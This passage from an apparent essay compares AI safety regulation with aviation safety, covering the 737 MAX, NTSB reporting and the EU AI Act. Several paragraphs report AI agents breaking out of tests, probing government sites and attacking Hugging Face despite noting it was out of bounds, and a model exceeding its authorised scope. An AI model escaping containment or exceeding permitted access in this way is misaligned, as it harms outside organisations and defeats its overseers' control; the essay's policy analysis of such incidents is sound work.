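Mitchell's reply rests on society's resilience rather than on how AI develops. She told The Hub that complex systems are fragile but also resilient, and that layers of institutions and technologies protect society from sudden shocks. A terrorist who asked an AI system for a weapon would still need materials and skilled helpers, and would have to avoid the police. LeCun added that people with good intentions are more numerous and better funded than those with bad ones, and so will have more powerful AI. He noted that social media companies already use AI to take down terrorist propaganda.

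Resilience has a good record. People have recovered from plagues and world wars, and Hugging Face noticed the July break-in before OpenAI did. But LeCun's version assumes that the defenders can control their own AI. If nobody has solved alignment, spending more only produces a more powerful system with the same problem. The defending AI might also share a fault with the attacking one, particularly if the same company made both. And some harm is easier to do than to prevent. To defend against an engineered virus, for example, people have to make a vaccine and get it to billions of others.

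Mitchell also doubts that anyone has shown how AI could cause human extinction. In the debate she called the fear unfounded speculation and compared it to restricting vaccines because of imagined dangers, which could do harm. She thinks it is a fallacy to imagine that a machine smarter than people in every way would wipe them out while trying to fix the climate, since a machine that intelligent would understand that nobody wanted that. She also told The Hub that the famous story of GPT-4 hiring and deceiving a human worker left out how much a person had guided the model and that the model could not use the web.

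Mitchell was right to correct the story about GPT-4, but agents have since become much more independent. Her argument about common sense has also held up poorly, because a system can understand what people want without acting on it. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the company was out of bounds and then attacked it anyway.

Her demand for a mechanism is harder to answer. Some critics reply that a beginner can't predict which moves a chess grandmaster will use to beat him but can be sure he will lose. This assumes that the AI system is as far ahead of all humanity as a grandmaster is of a beginner, and that thinking alone is enough to win in the world, as it is in chess. But an AI system would have to obtain materials, wait for experiments and avoid notice, and each of these gives people a chance to stop it.

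People disagree over the numbers partly because they judge such steps differently. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps. If each has a one in ten chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have succeeded, the risk is one in a million. If each has an even chance, the risk is one in 64. The lack of a proven mechanism is a reason to doubt high estimates. But nobody has good measurements for most of the steps, so it doesn't justify comparing the risk to that of an asteroid, for which astronomers do have measurements.

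### The climber and the chalk

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that refinement could make matters worse. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a death.

Their argument about AI has four premises:

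1. A serious failure, which they define as one directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, will happen.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the result to be.
3. Safety work raises the power that AI can be expected to have at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It seems to follow that people should not do safety work. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false. They don't extend the argument to aviation, because maintenance checklists do not obviously make aircraft more dangerous. Even if checklists did encourage airlines to buy bigger aircraft, which kill more people when they crash, the benefits of flying would outweigh that harm. But the philosophers say the argument would have more force in aviation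 too if engineers were working towards a vehicle that carried millions of people.

Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than danger grows, so failure may never come. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can become. They add that safety requires ever greater precision, while a powerful system can do damage almost at random. And even if AI strengthens safeguards and dangers equally, they argue, chance will sometimes put the dangers ahead.

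The philosophers' first premise depends on safety no longer improving beyond some level, which they make plausible but do not prove. In the ruin model, each generation has some chance of a serious failure, but that chance shrinks so quickly that the total chance of one ever happening is only about 35 per cent. If the chance per generation stops shrinking at 1 per cent, failure becomes certain in the long run, although the total chance would take 69 generations to reach 50 per cent.

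A second group of defenders would concentrate on limiting the damage from a failure, which challenges the second premise. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such measures have the same fallible parts, and that undoing harm is often harder than preventing it. They add that these measures may make the timing of a failure less predictable, which raises the average damage if each year of delay adds more damage than the last. Suppose damage is the square of the number of years before the failure. A failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15, the average date is the same, but the average damage is 125.

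A third reply is to look beyond the first failure. Some would say the benefits of AI outweigh even a terrible accident. The philosophers consider this a dangerous gamble. Others would say that if catastrophe is coming anyway, people should at least prevent the smaller disasters on the way. The philosophers doubt that anyone can be so sure catastrophe is coming, and warn that if AI seems safe, it could attract funding that brings the catastrophe sooner.

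The version closest to LeCun's view is that people learn from a failure and so prevent later ones. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb, and that organisations may be too slow to apply what they learn. The second point is a fair worry after the events at OpenAI. The first overlooks that a climber who survives a fall may climb differently next time. Airliners became safe largely because lessons from each accident made later ones less likely, so treating the climbs as unconnected assumes that the learning LeCun relies on doesn't happen. But learning doesn't help if the first fall kills the climber, a point on which the philosophers and Yudkowsky agree.

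The third premise is weaker than it looks, because only some safety work acts like chalk, helping the climber get higher before a fall. Training a chatbot to be polite and reliable probably helps its maker sell it and pay for a more powerful one. Red-teaming has nearly the opposite effect, because it causes failures early, when they do little damage, much as a climber practises falling from a low height. Requiring a company to correct the faults in one model before it trains a larger one also slows the growth in power.

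Developers can also back off, which is LeCun's fallback when he says that people will not build AI if they can't make it safe. A company would have to notice the danger in time to stop, and accept that its rivals might continue.

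## Was it engineers alone who made flying safe?

When an aircraft maker discovers a dangerous fault, regulators can ground every affected aircraft, so the decision to stop flying is not the maker's alone. They can then require its rivals to apply the same lesson. Regulators and investigators got involved in aviation much earlier than in LeCun's account of new technologies, where governments set safety standards only near the end. Engineers learned a great deal because of their involvement.

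### How one crash became several rules

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descending towards Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain ridge, killing all 92 people on board. A controller had cleared the crew for the approach, and they took this as permission to descend at once, despite the high ground ahead. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and barely missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but it had no regular way to warn TWA's.

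The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. The board works out the probable cause of an accident and sends recommendations to the FAA, which must respond to them, but it cannot make rules or punish anyone. American law bars the board's reports from lawsuits for damages, so finding the cause stays separate from deciding who pays. In 1975 Congress made the board fully independent of the transport department, which includes the FAA, because investigators sometimes have to criticise the regulator.

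After the Dulles crash, the FAA clarified when a crew cleared for an approach may descend. It also made large airliners carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. It started a confidential reporting scheme to learn from near misses before a crash happened. Pilots distrusted a scheme run by the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA took it over in 1976. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an honest mistake if the pilot reports it within ten days. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, an essay from November 2026, explains that regulators still punish gross negligence and deliberate misconduct.

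Type certification applies such lessons to new designs, which have to meet the latest rules. For aircraft already in service, the FAA issues directives that give owners a deadline to inspect or repair them. If the danger is too urgent to wait for repairs, the FAA grounds the fleet.

Liability gives companies a financial reason to comply. Under an international treaty, an airline owes up to roughly $200,000 for a passenger's death whether or not it was at fault, and more unless it can show it was not negligent. But lawsuits are a poor way to find the causes of accidents, because a company that expects to be sued has reason to admit as little as possible.

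These institutions still fail sometimes. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near a Washington airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB found records of more than 15,000 times in about three years when airliners and helicopters had come close to each other near that airport. Like OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack, the FAA had the warnings and did not act on them in time. It cut the airport's arrivals from 36 an hour to 26 only after the collision, and later raised the limit to 30. UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* reports that a review for Congress still found some of the same weaknesses in November 2026.

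Americans now disagree about whether the air safety system is under strain. Daleo reports in *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety* that the NTSB publicly objected when the writer James Fallows suggested that the foundations of air safety might be cracking. One measure has improved. Runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be, fell from 33 per million take-offs and landings in 2023 to 26 so far in 2026.

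### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows what can happen when a manufacturer does much of the regulator's work. For the MAX, Boeing mounted larger engines further forward on the basic 737 design, first certified in 1967. This made the nose tend to rise when the wing was already at a steep angle to the air. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose back down.

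Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, and it needed two kinds of measurement to activate. During flight tests in 2016, engineers extended it to low speeds, let it move the tail about four times as far, and made it activate based on a single angle sensor. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

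In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether one faulty sensor could cause the MCAS software to act on false data. Boeing judged the risk acceptable, partly because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. But it had also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Airlines did not want to pay for simulator training, and Boeing had promised one customer a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required it.

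The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification on its behalf, and some FAA staff did not know how powerful MCAS had become. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boeing certified 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of the employees acting for the FAA said they felt undue pressure from managers, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

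On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air MAX soon after it left Jakarta. The captain brought the nose back up more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the sea, killing 189 people. The aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, when a third pilot in the cockpit helped the crew switch off the motor that moved the tail. That crew's written report left out details that could have alerted the next pilots.

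The FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December it estimated internally that, without a repair, the fault could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. On 10 March 2019, MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines MAX after another sensor failed. The crash killed 157 people, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. China grounded the MAX the next day, and much of the world followed before the FAA grounded it on 13 March.

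The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once each time they detect a high angle, and never pushes the nose down with more force than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column. Pilots also had to practise in a simulator. A 2020 law limited manufacturers' authority to certify their own safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA.

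Aircraft engineers had known for decades not to let one failed part bring down an airliner. The 737 MAX crashed because Boeing ignored that lesson, and because the regulator that was supposed to enforce it had left too much of the checking to Boeing.

### Europe's first enforcement test

No AI company needs a type certificate for a frontier model. The European Union's AI Act gives it the strongest powers over such models. The Act puts extra duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is one of them. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that these companies must evaluate their models, attack them to find weaknesses, protect them from hackers and report serious incidents.

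The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its maker up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Later that month, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release.

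In October, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, and some think it covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model gets out of its test and affects the European market.

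On this reading, the Commission can act only after a test has gone wrong. Aviation regulators step in earlier. In the United States, a new design needs an experimental certificate before its first test flight, and the certificate's conditions usually keep the aircraft away from crowded areas.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends aviation's detailed documentation and independent checks as a model for AI. But it says the parallel with aviation software is limited, because an AI model may gain abilities that nobody foresaw and may be dangerous while its maker is still developing it.

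*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) identifies another gap in the rules. They apply to the trained model, but a developer can later make that model much more capable by giving it better tools or more computing time for each answer. By contrast, an airline would need a new approval to fit bigger engines to its aircraft.

### Accords, lawsuits and near misses

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The companies will largely police themselves, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

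Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards may still count in American lawsuits. In 1932 a court found a tugboat's owner negligent because the boat had no working radio. Few tugs carried one, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A court could similarly hold an AI company to official guidance from NIST, which suggests having a plan to halt work on a system that is too dangerous. However, Kierans and colleagues use nuclear power to show the limits of liability. A nuclear accident could cost more than the whole industry could pay, which makes the threat of a lawsuit much weaker.

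A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The Californian and European rules cover serious incidents, so they would leave out many near misses. If OpenAI had used a scheme like NASA's to share its early sightings of agents getting online, the other companies whose agents reached outside systems in 2026 might have checked their own sandboxes sooner.

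*Look to the Skies* proposes an international body for AI modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets common safety standards and leaves national regulators to enforce them. Governments meeting in Chicago in 1944 agreed to create ICAO. The British and Americans fought over routes and fares and never really settled the question. But an American delegate, Fiorello La Guardia, joked that "everybody is against bad weather," and subcommittees did agree on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences.

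Regroup Playbook proposes separating AI safety from disputes over trade and computer chips in the same way. That may be harder than it was in Chicago, because a safety rule that delays a powerful model affects what AI companies and governments are competing over, whereas a common weather report doesn't take away any airline's advantage.

### Groundings without a regulator

AI companies have sometimes grounded their own models. OpenAI described one pause in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and the Associated Press reported a later one in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The table compares these pauses with three groundings of Boeing aircraft.

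| What stopped | Who decided | For how long | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787, 2013, after battery failures | FAA | About three months | FAA approval of a redesigned battery system |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Regulators worldwide | 20 months in the United States | FAA approval of new software and training |
| Boeing 737 MAX 9, 2024, after a panel blew out in flight | FAA | About three weeks | Inspections by a method the FAA approved |
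| OpenAI's training of its latest models for release, August 2026 | OpenAI | Two weeks | OpenAI's own decision |
| Work with tools by OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | OpenAI | No date announced | OpenAI's confidence in its new safeguards |

The FAA sometimes grounds aircraft before anyone has died, as it did after the 787 and MAX 9 incidents. OpenAI's pauses support LeCun's fallback argument, because they show a company stopping work when it noticed a danger. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

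But OpenAI decided for itself when its repairs were good enough, and its pauses did not bind anyone else. A company in that position loses ground to its rivals every week it waits, so it has much the same reason to hurry that Boeing had.

### Who checks the companies?

Outside evaluators could supply some of the missing independence. Regroup Playbook reports that leading AI companies have begun to give such evaluators the same access to models that staff have. Brundage and colleagues sort possible audits into four levels and consider the first the best of current practice. At that level, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors at the fourth level could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out a third- or fourth-level audit.

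They conclude from the MAX that auditors must be independent and know the technology well, or they become "rubber stamps". They prefer private auditors under public oversight because governments struggle to match industry salaries. That could recreate Boeing's conflict of interest if AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, so they call for new ways of paying auditors and a body to audit them. Brundage works at an institute that promotes such audits, so he has a stake in the idea.

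Brundage and colleagues also see limits to the comparison. AI systems change so often that an audit could become misleading within days or weeks, so they want its findings to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change. The science of AI safety is also much younger than the science behind other industries' inspections.

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded several AI and data companies, doubts that testing before release can do much. In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026), he argues that nobody could certify what a general system will do with a tool that does not exist yet. He would keep such tests as a minimum but rely mainly on continuous monitoring, incident investigations, and legal protection for companies that disclose faults and fix them quickly.

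Aviation already does most of this alongside certification, and the MAX is a good reason to keep both. Investigators found the problem with MCAS only after a crash had killed 189 people. A stricter check of the design could have found it before the crash.

### Is it too early to regulate?

In October 2023, LeCun told the *Financial Times* that regulating the leading AI models would be like regulating jet airlines in 1925, before jets existed. *Today in the Markets* reposts the *Financial Times* passage.

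Governments were already regulating aircraft in 1925. The Paris Convention of 1919 was in force in much of Europe, and Britain licensed pilots and inspected aircraft. The United States followed in 1926, partly at the request of aviation companies, which thought flying would never become a large business unless the government made it safer. These rules created the inspectors and procedures that jets later had to satisfy. *Radical Optionality* similarly argues that governments will need years to build the ability to oversee AI that transforms society, so they cannot wait until such AI exists to start.

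LeCun's objection is narrower than his example suggests. PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* reports that he told the Financial Times that regulating "research and development" was counterproductive, but he accepts standards for widely used technology. That distinction would be sensible if research stayed in the laboratory, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a research test.

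He also accused leading companies of wanting "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". He meant they would welcome rules too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* reports that he considers control of AI by a few companies the most dangerous outcome. Meta, his employer at the time, competed with those companies and gave away many of its models, so it had something to lose from such rules.

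Aviation partly supports this worry. Two manufacturers make nearly all the world's large airliners, and the cost of certification helps keep newcomers out, though the cost of developing an airliner is probably a bigger obstacle. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* counters that not every safety rule is regulatory capture, and that some challengers to the leading companies also want government to step in.

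A regulator can also become too close to the company it oversees, as the FAA did with Boeing. To fix this, the FAA needed more experts of its own and less dependence on Boeing's, not fewer rules.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology", make a more detailed case for restraint in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They call an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm that has not happened yet, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

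Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue against trying to keep dangerous AI from spreading, as governments have tried to do with nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls can focus on enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no such bottleneck, and rivals can match the best models within months. A government that tried to hold those rivals back would need ever wider powers over what companies release and researchers publish. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society harder to hurt, for instance by helping hospitals and power grids find their security flaws and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

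By their criteria, aviation's rules are not very extraordinary. Type certification restricts an aircraft before it has hurt anyone, but it burdens the company that would be responsible for a crash, and governments introduced it through ordinary laws. Narayanan and Kapoor also write mainly about criminals and hostile states misusing AI, not about accidents caused by a developer's own agents. They support transparency and auditing, so they disagree less with people who want aviation-style rules than their essay's title suggests.

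Resilience and regulation can also support each other. In autumn 2026, work on an old telephone line flooded the FAA's network with bad data and disrupted its radar and radio links. Regroup Playbook reports that the FAA stopped flights across the country, and that more than 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely over four hours. Controllers could guide them down because they had procedures ready for such a failure.

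### Decades against months

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, accepts that flying became extremely safe, with about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. But in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, he points out that deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold, which at a steady pace means halving about every seven and a half years. He writes that "we don't have 50 years" to make AI safe.

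In mid-2026, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic each estimated that METR's time horizon, a measure of AI capability, was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow 32-fold in the 20 months that the 737 MAX was grounded. A regulator that took that long to review a faulty AI model might clear it after almost everyone had stopped using it. However, a longer time horizon does not make a model proportionally more dangerous, and METR has trouble measuring the newest models.

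Barak adds that AI safety is harder to measure than aviation safety. An airline can count safe landings, but a general AI system can go wrong in about as many ways as people can, so a regulator might struggle to tell whether AI was becoming safer, even with plenty of data.

Software can be fixed faster than aircraft, an advantage that Barak's comparison leaves out. Airlines fly an aircraft for 20 or 30 years, so a safer design takes decades to replace an older one. An AI company can give every user of its chatbot a repaired model within a day. People also use the chatbot so much that common faults show up quickly. Some of the learning that took aviation decades might take AI only a few years.

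Fast repair still needs preparation. Barak notes that better ways of finding software flaws would have helped little if companies had not already built a secure way to deliver patches. People can also be slow to act on a known weakness. In 1996 researchers found flaws in MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Practical attacks followed in 2004, yet many systems still used MD5 in 2020. Kierans and colleagues add that a developer cannot simply patch out a dangerous ability that a model has learned, and may have to retrain the model.

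Quick delivery does not speed up investigators or regulators. The Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which relays a Bloomberg report. That would be five or six months after the attack on Hugging Face, and any new rule would take longer.
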